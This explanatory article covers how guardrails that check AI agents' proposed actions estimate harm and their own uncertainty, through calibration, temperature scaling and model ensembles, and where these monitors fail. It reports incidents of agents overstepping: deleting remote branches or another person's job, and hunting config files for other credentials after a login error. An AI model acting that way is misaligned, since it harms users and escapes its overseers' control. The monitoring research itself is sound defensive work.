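# How an AI agent's guardrail can estimate and act on its own uncertainty about unfamiliar actions

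## What a guardrail decides and what it may not know

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools. Anthropic's usage study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it do things such as run code, call external programs and message other agents. The tools are ordinary software, such as a shell that executes commands, a client that sends web requests or a connection to a database. An agent with a shell can directly run a command that erases a directory, whereas a chatbot can only write out the command for a person, who then decides whether to run it.

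A guardrail is a program that judges each action an agent proposes before the action runs. Many guardrails are language models. A trained model that does the judging, alone or as the main part of a larger guardrail, is usually called a guard model. Guardrails already check agents' actions on real computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that on several subscription plans, the company's coding agent routes tool calls through a classifier instead of prompting the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's Codex, where a separate agent reviews actions that would reach outside the sandbox, the closed-off part of the computer where the coding agent may work freely.

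A guardrail of this kind returns an answer for every action, including actions unlike any in its training or tests. Its answers are least reliable for these actions, but may look no different from its other answers.

### One check, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space on a server. The agent lists a directory and then proposes to delete a file, at which point the guardrail runs. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the guardrail's input as four items: the user's request, the specifications of the available tools, the history of earlier actions with their results, and the candidate action.

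Real guardrails often get less than that. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the request, the full arguments of the proposed call, the tool's declared format, notes on its effects and at most 20 earlier steps, but not the agent's reasoning. The classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The developers strip out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check, and tool results because they may carry hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent wants to delete "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the identifier in a query result or made it up. Some of a guardrail's uncertainty therefore comes from information missing from its inputs, and more training on the same inputs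 would not remove it.

From the inputs the guardrail forms a harm probability, its estimate of how likely the action is to cause a specified harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how such a probability can break down. Write *s* for the current state of the computer, *a* for the action and *s′* for a state that might follow:

P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(harm | s′), summed over every possible s′

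The formula multiplies the chance of each possible result of the action by the chance that this result counts as harm, then adds up the products. If there is a 2% chance that somebody still needs the file, and losing a needed file counts as harm, the harm probability is 2%. The guardrail may mispredict what the command will do, or it may predict the result correctly but misjudge whether it counts as harm. A guard model rarely calculates this sum explicitly. It usually produces a score or just a verdict directly, and the formula defines what the score should equal.

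Finally, the guardrail compares its estimate with a threshold. With a limit of 5%, it allows the deletion, whose estimated probability of harm is 2%. Bengio and colleagues propose a rule of this form, which rejects any action whose probability of harm is too high. The verdict is usually allow or block, though *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen, distinguishes allowed, unrelated and unsafe actions. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* also treats an invalid reply, an error or a timeout as a block. This covers a guardrail that fails to answer, but not one that returns a valid reply containing a number with no basis.

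### Misses, false blocks and calibration

A guardrail can make two kinds of error. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-block rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions it stops. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks.

Existing guard models strike very different balances between missing unsafe actions and blocking safe ones, and a single accuracy figure would not show most of that difference. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, ShieldAgent-THU missed 3.6% of the unsafe actions but blocked 57.7% of the safe ones, while TS-Guard missed 25.3% of the unsafe actions and blocked only 5.6% of the safe ones.

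A threshold of 5% also assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that of the actions rated 10% likely to do harm, 10% do. A guard model can separate harmful actions from harmless ones without being calibrated. If it scored every harmful action at 0.9 and every harmless one at 0.8, a cut-off at 0.85 would separate them perfectly, but the scores would be useless as probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in practice. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers it tested, but their confidence estimates were less reliable.

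Even a well-calibrated guardrail can be badly wrong about one kind of action, because calibration is measured over a whole population of actions. Suppose a guardrail gives each of 1,000 actions a 2% chance of doing harm, and 20 of them do harm. The guardrail is perfectly calibrated on these actions. Now suppose 990 of them were of familiar kinds and 15 of those did harm, while the other ten were of unfamiliar kinds and five of those did harm. Half of the unfamiliar actions were harmful, but a calibration check on all 1,000 would not show this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make the same point about medicine in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, not how reliable the test is on average.

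In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. A guardrail could perform very badly on these calls and still have excellent average accuracy, even though they can be the ones that matter most.

### Two actions, both rated 2%

An agent might propose deleting a scratch file it created an hour earlier, and also propose calling an internal company interface, `ledger-sync`, with the instruction `reconcile`. The guardrail might rate each action 2% likely to do harm.

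The scratch-file estimate is based on thousands of similar deletions. About one in fifty caused trouble, usually because somebody wanted the file the next day. More examples would hardly change the estimate. The remaining uncertainty about any one deletion is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the outcome itself and remains even with full knowledge of the process.

The guardrail's training data contain nothing about `ledger-sync`. Its `reconcile` command might only compare two sets of accounts and report the differences, which is harmless, or it might overwrite both sets to make them agree, which does harm half the time. If the guardrail in effect gives the harmless reading a weight of 96% and the dangerous one 4%, its average estimate of the probability of harm is 0.04 × 50%, or 2%. But the true probability is either zero or 50%, and one page of documentation would settle which.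 This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge that more data or a better model could supply.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up. They also borrow the example of a weather forecaster who is quite certain one day that the chance of rain is 50%, and on another day gives 20% as a best guess from thin data. The 20% forecast sounds more informative but has less evidence behind it.

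Even when both actions come out at 2%, the source of the uncertainty matters if the decision-maker can refuse, wait or find out more, and a guardrail can often do one of these. Looking up `reconcile` would change the verdict if the action turned out to be harmful, but studying scratch files further would not change anything. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source may be irrelevant when the decision-maker must choose at once, as Bayesians often argue.

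A worse problem with the interface call is that the weights of 96% and 4% may be worthless. The 2% is a fair summary of the evidence available to the guardrail if the weights rest on real experience of how internal interfaces behave, but it has no real evidence behind it if they only reflect the word "reconcile" appearing near harmless reporting tools in the training data. This is why the scratch-file estimate deserves trust and the interface estimate does not.

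The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than these examples suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a coin toss is no longer pure chance to anyone who knows the coin's full physical state, so the classification depends on how the situation is modeled. Similarly, a guardrail with access to the list of running jobs could foresee some of the scratch-file accidents. Measuring the two kinds separately is even harder. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which estimators meant for aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimators meant for epistemic uncertainty. The distinction is useful for thinking about what a guardrail lacks, but a program that claims to output the two quantities separately deserves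 some suspicion.

### Harmful, unusual, or badly judged

People who discuss guardrails often confuse three questions: whether an action is harmful, whether it is unusual, and whether the guardrail's judgment of it is reliable. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

| Proposed action | Harmful? | Unusual? | Is the harm estimate reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file | Rarely | No | Yes |
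| Delete a scratch file with a bizarre name | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Run a common delete command on a shared resource | Often | It looks routine | Not if the inputs leave out who owns the resource |
| Call `ledger-sync` for the first time | Unknown | Yes | No |

An action is novel here if it differs from the guardrail's training and test cases in a way that could change whether it is harmful. A file name like `zzq_🦑_final(7).tmp` may match nothing in the training data, but it doesn't make an action novel because it has no bearing on whether anyone needs the file.

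Mistaking a harmful action for a routine one is the more dangerous confusion. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed branches by pattern matching and issued a command to delete the remote copies, when the user may have meant only the local ones. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to somebody else. These commands were dangerous because of their targets. Developers type similar commands every day, so a detector of strange commands would have been unlikely to flag them.

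A guardrail can sometimes judge unfamiliar risks nearly as well as familiar ones. Zheng and colleagues trained a guard model on examples of only two sources of risk and tested it on six others. It reached 74.9% accuracy on the six, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight sources and 49.6% for the base model. This is decent evidence that some of what a guard model learns carries over to new sources of risk. But the test was fairly easy, because the synthetic training data followed the benchmark's own scheme of tools and risks. A company's private accounting interface would differ more from the training data.

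A guardrail is reliable, or competent, on a given kind of action if its harm estimate is accurate enough to act on. Low stated uncertainty does not prove competence, because a model's uncertainty describes its own beliefs, and only a comparison with outcomes can show whether those beliefs are accurate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticises machine-learning research for blurring this distinction.

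*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) uses a second model to estimate the probability that a guardrail's verdict is correct, given the input and the verdict. This probability is closely related to competence, and estimating it does not change the verdict. The paper's results for three openly available guard models show why such an estimate is needed. Across 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and harmless text, the models had average miss rates of 46% to 59% and false-block rates of 6% to 10%.

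Each time, the second model judged verdicts on a dataset it had seen no examples from. For Granite Guardian, the weakest guard model, assuming that every verdict was right would have been correct 58% of the time. GPT-5.4, a general model given ten labelled examples from other datasets, correctly judged whether the verdict was right 84% of the time. Results were worse for Qwen3Guard. No method beat the assumption that every verdict was right on more than eight of the 13 datasets, which shows that an estimate of a guard model's competence can also fail on unfamiliar material.

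A correct verdict is also slightly different from a competent estimate. If `reconcile` turns out to be harmless, the guardrail that allowed it at an estimated 2% risk of harm was right by luck. But if a guardrail allows fifty scratch-file deletions at 2% each, about one should go wrong even when the estimates are accurate.

### Why novel actions keep arriving

Even a guardrail trained on a great many actions is likely to meet unfamiliar ones, because agents keep getting new tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant standard for connecting agents to software. Over that period, tools that change something in the outside world, rather than only read or analyse, grew from 27% to 65% of use. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate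 a whole browser or computer, where the range of possible actions has no obvious limit. The share of new tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, written with AI help also rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

Existing tools also change, so a guardrail may be judging a new program even when it has seen the tool's name many times. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the version histories of 515 tool servers and found that later releases had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

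A long run can also be unfamiliar as a sequence even when each step is familiar, and a checker that receives only the last 20 steps may miss the earlier one that made the current action dangerous. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but Anthropic found that turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Many guard models learned from single prompts or short conversations, and *AgentDoG* (2026) suggests that long records of tool use are out-of-distribution for them, meaning drawn from a different source than their training data. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, three guard models built for ordinary content moderation averaged between 46.5% and 58.3% accuracy on full agent runs, while GPT-5.4, a general model, reached 83%.

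Agents are also becoming more capable. Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A more capable agent finds routes that nobody wrote a test for. When one agent in Anthropic's incident log hit a login error, where a weaker agent might have stopped, it began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work.

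So besides estimating harm, a guardrail must estimate how well it can judge the action at hand. It has to do this during the check, with no correct answer available for comparison, and then act on the result. When there is reason to doubt its 2% estimate, it must still block the call to `ledger-sync`, let it run, or ask somebody who knows what `reconcile` does.

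## Confidence scores from a single guard model

A guard model that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" also computes a probability for each word. Reading these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, so they are a natural first place to look for signs that a verdict is unreliable.

### Reading a score

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. To score an action, a developer goes to the position of the verdict, keeps only the logits *z* of "safe" and "unsafe", and rescales them so that the two probabilities add up to one:

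P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

If the logit of "safe" is 3.9 higher than that of "unsafe", P(unsafe) is 2%, and the model's confidence in its verdict of "safe" is 98%. P(unsafe) is the probability that the model outputs the word "unsafe", which matches the probability of harm only if the model has been trained to make the two match.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. It is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the options, which is 0.69 for a 50–50 split and 0.10 for a 98–2 split. When the guard model chooses between two words for its verdict, entropy adds no information beyond the token probability, because it always falls as the favoured word becomes more likely. It can add information when the model writes out its reasoning, because a developer can average the entropy over the whole text. A developer can also draw several answers from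 the model and measure how much they differ in meaning.

The model can also state its confidence in words or on a scale. Developers sometimes have no alternative, because some companies hide their models' token probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) collected both stated confidence and token probabilities from six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Stated confidence was closer to actual accuracy for all six models, but token probabilities were better at ranking wrong verdicts below right ones.

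That result may not carry over to other tests. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even when the answers are the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Stated confidence also tends to be too high, and according to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), training models to follow instructions and please human raters raises it further.

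### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over the bins b

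Here is the calculation for an invented guard model with 200 verdicts.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 12 (60%) | 0 points | 0.0 |
| 70–90% | 40 | 80% | 28 (70%) | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 140 | 98% | 126 (90%) | 8 points | 5.6 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 7.6 points, which some papers write as 0.076.

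*Safety Reconstructed* adds a measure of the most dangerous mistakes, the overconfident error rate, which is the share of all verdicts that are wrong despite a confidence above 90%. In the table, it is 14 out of 200, or 7%. A guardrail that sent every verdict below 90% confidence to a person would send 60 verdicts and catch 20 of the 34 mistakes, but miss the other 14.

A low ECE does not make a guard model useful. If a model gave every verdict a confidence of 60% and was right 60% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but its scores would not help anyone choose which verdicts to check. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE (12.7 points) but missed 54% of the harmful items. An overall ECE can also hide a large difference between harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, so its ECE was 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones.

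### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of the question. It used token probabilities from nine guard models on 12 public datasets of chat prompts and responses. For several models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most of the plotted predictions had confidence between 90% and 100%. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4 points for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4 points for responses (MD-Judge).

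Calibration also depended on which model had written the text. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5 points on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4 points on responses from Solar. Even the most accurate classifier on a set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard, was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9 points.

Two later studies suggest that calibration is still imperfect on ordinary chat text. Hu compared four dedicated guard models with the general-purpose models on the same items. On benchmarks with no documented overlap with their training data, the guard models had an average ECE of 13 points, against 20.5 for the general models. They also raised fewer false alarms, but some missed many harmful items outside the categories their developers designed them to cover. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items.

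*Safety Reconstructed* uses a different method to produce the score. Its guard model, LLaDA-Guard, is a masked-diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides parts of the prompt or response and measures how well it can restore them under the label "safe" and then under the label "unsafe". The label that gives the better reconstruction becomes the verdict. On seven benchmarks held out of training, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75 points, compared with 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard model and 10.9 for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 had 9.5, although it is a weaker classifier than those two.

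The improvement is real but uneven. LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 1.9 points on one benchmark to 16.0 on another. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new scoring method. The same model weights were less accurate with an ordinary one-word verdict, but the paper's calibration tables don't include that version.

### Why the scores are so extreme

Most guard models learn from examples with a single clear-cut label. Standard training penalises the model by −ln(p), where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.105 at 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. So even after the model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing its penalty by making its scores more extreme. If the data instead recorded that three in ten annotators disagreed with the majority label, the penalty for that example would be lowest at a score of 70%.

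Training on one-word verdicts also lets a model succeed by relying on a few telltale phrases. *Safety Reconstructed* tested this by revealing prompts from left to right and recording the score at each step. Ordinary guard models' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually.

Guard models for agents also show signs of this sharpening. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the average per-token entropy of guard models' output as they judged agents' tool calls, and found that it was much lower than that of general-purpose models. In a separate test, fine-tuning one general model on labelled examples cut its entropy from 0.74 to 0.61. Low entropy does not prove overconfidence, since a model that always writes in the same format will have low entropy anyway. But the entropy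 of their own guard model, TS-Guard, stayed fairly high during reasoning and dropped mainly at the verdict word, where a guardrail would look for signs of doubt.

Reasoning before the verdict can make the problem worse. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two guard models for text and images, one that outputs only a label and one that reasons first. The label-only model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3 points. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, probably because its written reasoning had already determined which verdict word would come next. This left almost no room to adjust the threshold. When the developers capped the false-block rate at 1%, the reasoning model caught only about a tenth as much harmful content as it did without the cap.

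Even without these habits, a model's score would not show whether an action is unfamiliar. The probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" must add up to one, so the score only shows which label fits better, and both may fit badly. LLaDA-Guard shows this clearly because it computes a separate fit for each label. Suppose the log-probability of a familiar text is −40 under "safe" and −44 under "unsafe". The difference is 4, which gives P(unsafe) = 1.8%. A bizarre text of the same length might have log-probabilities of −400 and −404. Both labels fit this text much worse, but the difference is still 4, so the score is still 1.8%.

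An ordinary guard model does not compute the separate fits. It could give the call to `ledger-sync` a score of 2% because it was trained on many similar calls, or because training turned a slight leaning into a strong one, and the score would look the same in both cases.

### Abstaining when entropy is high

A simple safeguard would let the model decide when its entropy is low and make it abstain when its entropy is high. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using general and medical questions. To compute one of their measures, semantic entropy, they sampled several answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and measured how the answers were spread over the groups.

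The rule failed when a model gave the same wrong answer every time. For Qwen3 4B, many correct and incorrect answers had a semantic entropy of about zero, so no entropy threshold could separate them. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based rules could not bring the error rate down to 15% while still letting the model answer a useful share of the questions. When the researchers set a threshold to meet a strict error target on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions was well above the target.

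Phillips and colleagues then added a correctness probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer will be right. The probe often gave different scores to answers with the same entropy, and combining it with entropy improved most results. The clearest exception was combining it with semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where the models were often wrong and the probe was harder to calibrate.

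These were short factual questions, so the study doesn't show how often guard models make the same kind of confident error. The remedy is also limited because the probe learns from answers already marked right or wrong, and nobody has marked any verdicts on `ledger-sync`.

### What happens on unfamiliar inputs

*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence of how confidence scores behave on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers tested a small version of Qwen3Guard on eight sets of chat prompts and responses, the material it was built for, and on three sets it was not built for. One of the three contained full records of agents using tools, and the other two required the guard model to apply a written policy supplied with each case. Besides ECE, the researchers reported F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a model catches most harmful cases and raises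 few false alarms.

| Input | F1 | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts and responses (eight sets) | 66 to 86 | 2 to 9 |
| Agent records | 10 | 49 |
| Agent records with a policy | 4 | 41 |
| Other interactions with a policy | 57 | 40 |

The 49-point gap on agent records must be mostly overconfidence, because the model's F1 on them was 10. Its accuracy fell much more than its confidence did, so its scores were little help in detecting the drop.

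Specialised models had the same weakness outside their specialty. PolicyGuard-4B had an ECE of 15 points on the policy benchmark released with it and 45 points on the agent records. Every publicly available guard model in the comparison had an ECE above 30 points on at least one of the three unfamiliar sets.

Other studies measured only accuracy and also found large drops. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. Mou and colleagues ran the same model on individual tool calls. It caught 85% of the unsafe calls in a dataset built around harmful user requests, which resemble the chat prompts it was trained on. It caught only 7.6% and 1.7% in two datasets where the danger often comes from something other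 than the user's request.

Training a guard model on agent actions helps a great deal, and the model can still work well in subject areas it wasn't trained on. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard partly on three domains of one agent benchmark and tested it on the other seven. It caught 93.9% of the unsafe calls in those seven domains, with an overall accuracy of 95.0%. Its accuracy was 91.7% on a separate benchmark not used in training.

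But the training and test calls all had the same format, and TS-Guard depended on it. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) took tool calls from the same benchmark collection and used a program to rewrite each one as a shell command. The program converted each command back to check that the tool and its arguments had not changed. Rewriting the calls this way raised TS-Guard's false-block rate on one dataset from 7.8% to 29%.

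Three other guard models for agents became 27 to 47 points more likely to block harmless actions on that dataset. StepGuard barely changed, and the error rates of the strongest general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, moved by at most 3.4 points. Converting the commands back before the check removes the problem for these rewrites, but not for arbitrary code an agent might write.

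The rewritten calls are not novel actions in the sense used here, because the new format does not affect whether they are harmful. A guard model can therefore misjudge an action that a person would immediately recognise as familiar.

### Correcting the scores with a temperature

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for overconfidence. It divides every logit by a single number *T*, the temperature, before converting the logits into probabilities. A temperature above one pulls all the scores towards 50%. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the highest probability to the correct labels on cases the model did not train on.

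In the worked table, verdicts with an average confidence of 98% were right 90% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of about 1.8 shrinks the difference between them from 3.9 to 2.2, which lowers the 98% confidence to 90%. It also brings confidence in the other two bins close to their true accuracy. The same correction raises a 2% harm score to 10%.

Hu found that temperature scaling works well on familiar material. The best temperatures for the six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But scaling changed neither the verdicts nor the order of the scores, so it cannot correct a model that scores a harmful action below a harmless one. With a fixed 5% limit, raising a score from 2% to 10% would turn an approval into a block, but raising the limit to match would restore exactly the old decisions.

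Temperature scaling depends only on the score, so it corrects familiar and unfamiliar actions in the same way. If the scratch-file deletion and the call to `ledger-sync` both start at 2%, both end at 10%. Suppose verdicts with 98% confidence are right 90% of the time on familiar actions but only 60% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The familiar actions then need a temperature of 1.8 and the unfamiliar ones need 9.6. A developer who has only familiar cases to fit will choose 1.8, which leaves the guardrail badly overconfident about unfamiliar actions.

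Pham and colleagues measured how much calibration error remains after such a correction. They trained a guard model, UniGuard, on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten as several kinds of input, such as a chat prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. Without any correction, its ECE on the three unfamiliar sets was 25 to 38 points. A temperature fitted on held-out cases from the training collection reduced this to between 12 and 22 points, which is still a large error. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found substantial error on unfamiliar questions after a different remedy, extra training in stating confidence. In one of its tests, ECE fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar questions and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. The corrected model was slightly worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions than the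 uncorrected model had been on familiar ones.

Liu and colleagues tried contextual calibration, a correction that needs no labelled cases. It gives the guard model an input with no content, such as "N/A", to see which label the model favours by default, and then cancels out that preference. The method worked well for chat prompts but left errors of 10 to 19 points on UniGuard's unfamiliar sets.

Pham and colleagues recommend a version of UniGuard that builds the correction into training. It penalises the model when its confidence in one version of a case exceeds the average probability it gives the correct label in the other versions. It penalises too much confidence twice as heavily as too little. This reduced ECE on the three unfamiliar sets to between 6 and 10 points.

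The penalty also made a confidence threshold more dependable. The researchers set a threshold that let the model decide at least 80% of the held-out training cases by itself and refer the rest to a person or a stronger model. On the unfamiliar sets, the model without the penalty decided only 34% to 42% of the cases, while the model with it decided 73% to 78%. The model without the penalty was more accurate on the cases it decided, so in this experiment the unreliable scores mainly created extra work for reviewers. On other inputs, unreliable scores could instead make the guardrail refer too few cases.

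Most of the unfamiliarity in these tests came from the input format or the policy to apply. Pham and colleagues do not claim that their method works for entirely new tools or new kinds of harm, and `ledger-sync` is a new tool.

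## Disagreement among several models

A developer can train several guard models and compare their answers to try to tell whether a score of 2% is well founded or an accident of training. The models should agree when the training data determine the answer, but may disagree when the data don't.

The standard form of this idea is the deep ensemble, which Kirsch (2024) describes in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. A developer trains several neural networks independently from different random starting points and averages their predictions. A guardrail that uses a deep ensemble sends each proposed action to every network. Five networks need about five times as much computation as one, though they can run at the same time.

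### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose the *M* members give harm probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄. Write H(p) for the entropy of a harm probability *p*, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The entropy of the average prediction then splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual members. The second, *I*, is their disagreement, technically called mutual information. It measures how much learning which member to believe would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average.

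Here is the calculation for two actions and five members.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probabilities | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 21% |
| Average probability | 5% | 5% |
| Entropy of the average | 0.199 nats | 0.199 nats |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.199 nats | 0.148 nats |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.051 nats |

For action B, a probability of 1% has an entropy of 0.056 nats and a probability of 21% has 0.514, so the members' average is (4 × 0.056 + 0.514) / 5, or 0.148. Subtracting this from 0.199 leaves 0.051.

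Researchers often call the members' average entropy aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement epistemic uncertainty, as Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) do in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* With an ideal ensemble, these labels would fit the two actions from the first section that both had a 2% probability of harm. Every member would assign 2% to the scratch-file deletion, so the disagreement would be zero. For the call to `ledger-sync`, 96% of the members would assign zero and 4% would assign 50%, so the average would again be 2%, but the disagreement would be 0.07 nats.

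A real ensemble is much smaller. If each of five members independently had a 96% chance of choosing the harmless reading, all five would choose it 82% of the time, and the guardrail would detect no disagreement. A small ensemble can therefore miss a dangerous reading even if training produces members that choose it at exactly the right rate.

### Acting on the mean, the maximum or the spread

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with a harm probability above 10%. If it uses the mean of the members' estimates, it allows both A and B. If it uses the maximum, it allows A and blocks B, because one member's estimate for B was 21%. If it refers an action to a person whenever the disagreement exceeds 0.03 nats, it allows A and refers B. Referring B makes sense only if the person's answer is worth the interruption.

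When the guardrail takes the mean, low harm estimates from several confident members can outweigh a high estimate from one that may have detected a real problem. Averaging the members' logits instead of their probabilities would nearly remove the warning about action B, giving it a harm probability of 1.9%.

Under the maximum rule, a single overcautious member can block a harmless action. If each of five members independently blocks 5% of harmless actions, the rule blocks 23% of them. The spread alone misses dangers that the members agree on. If all five rate an action 60% likely to do harm, the spread is zero. A guardrail therefore needs both the mean and the spread. It could, for instance, add the standard deviation of the members' answers to their mean, which leaves action A at 5% and raises B to 13%.

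Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared similar rules for reward models, which rate a language model's responses, in *Helping or Herding?* They combined five models' scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Taking the minimum reward corresponds to taking the maximum harm probability, since both use the most pessimistic estimate. The differences were generally small, with the mean at or near the top. The minimum did worst overall, although both it and the mean minus the standard deviation slightly beat the mean in one task with smaller models. But the researchers measured the average quality of responses, and a guardrail that must catch a few very harmful actions has more reason to act on a single model's high estimate of harm.

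*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, sends the record of an agent's run to a human reviewer if the language models judging it reach materially different verdicts. The run is over by then, so a slow review does no harm. A guardrail that did the same would make the agent wait for the reviewer each time the judges disagreed.

### Visible and invisible error

Disagreement among models can reveal an error only if they do not all make it. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much error disagreement misses. They compared 72 sets of similar public models on web text from August 2026. Most of these models differed only in their random training seed or in small changes to the training recipe. They also trained their own small models, which predict text one character at a time.

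The models' task was to predict the next token. A model's loss is its average −ln(p) penalty for the token that actually came next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write. The researchers treat the loss above this floor as epistemic and split it in two:

average member's loss − floor = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − floor)

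The first part on the right is the improvement from combining the members' predictions. It is zero if they all agree and grows as their predictions differ, so it shows up as disagreement. The second part is the error that remains after combining them, which disagreement does not reveal. It includes every mistake that all the members share, for instance because models of that size cannot represent the right answer. If the floor were 1.0, the average member's loss 1.5 and the ensemble's loss 1.4, the epistemic loss would be 0.5, and 0.1 of that, or 20%, would show up as disagreement.

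This split shows that the usual labels in the entropy formula are misleading, because ignorance shared by all the members is counted in their average entropy, the term labelled aleatoric (due to chance). If five guard models all gave the call to `ledger-sync` a harm probability of 2%, the formula would count all of the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though a page of documentation could remove it.

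Both parts of the loss shrink as models grow. Disagreement fell roughly as N^(−γ), where *N* is the number of parameters and γ ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the model family. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduced disagreement by 17% to 37%. Mutual information followed a similar trend to the researchers' main measure, which combines the members by averaging their log-probabilities.

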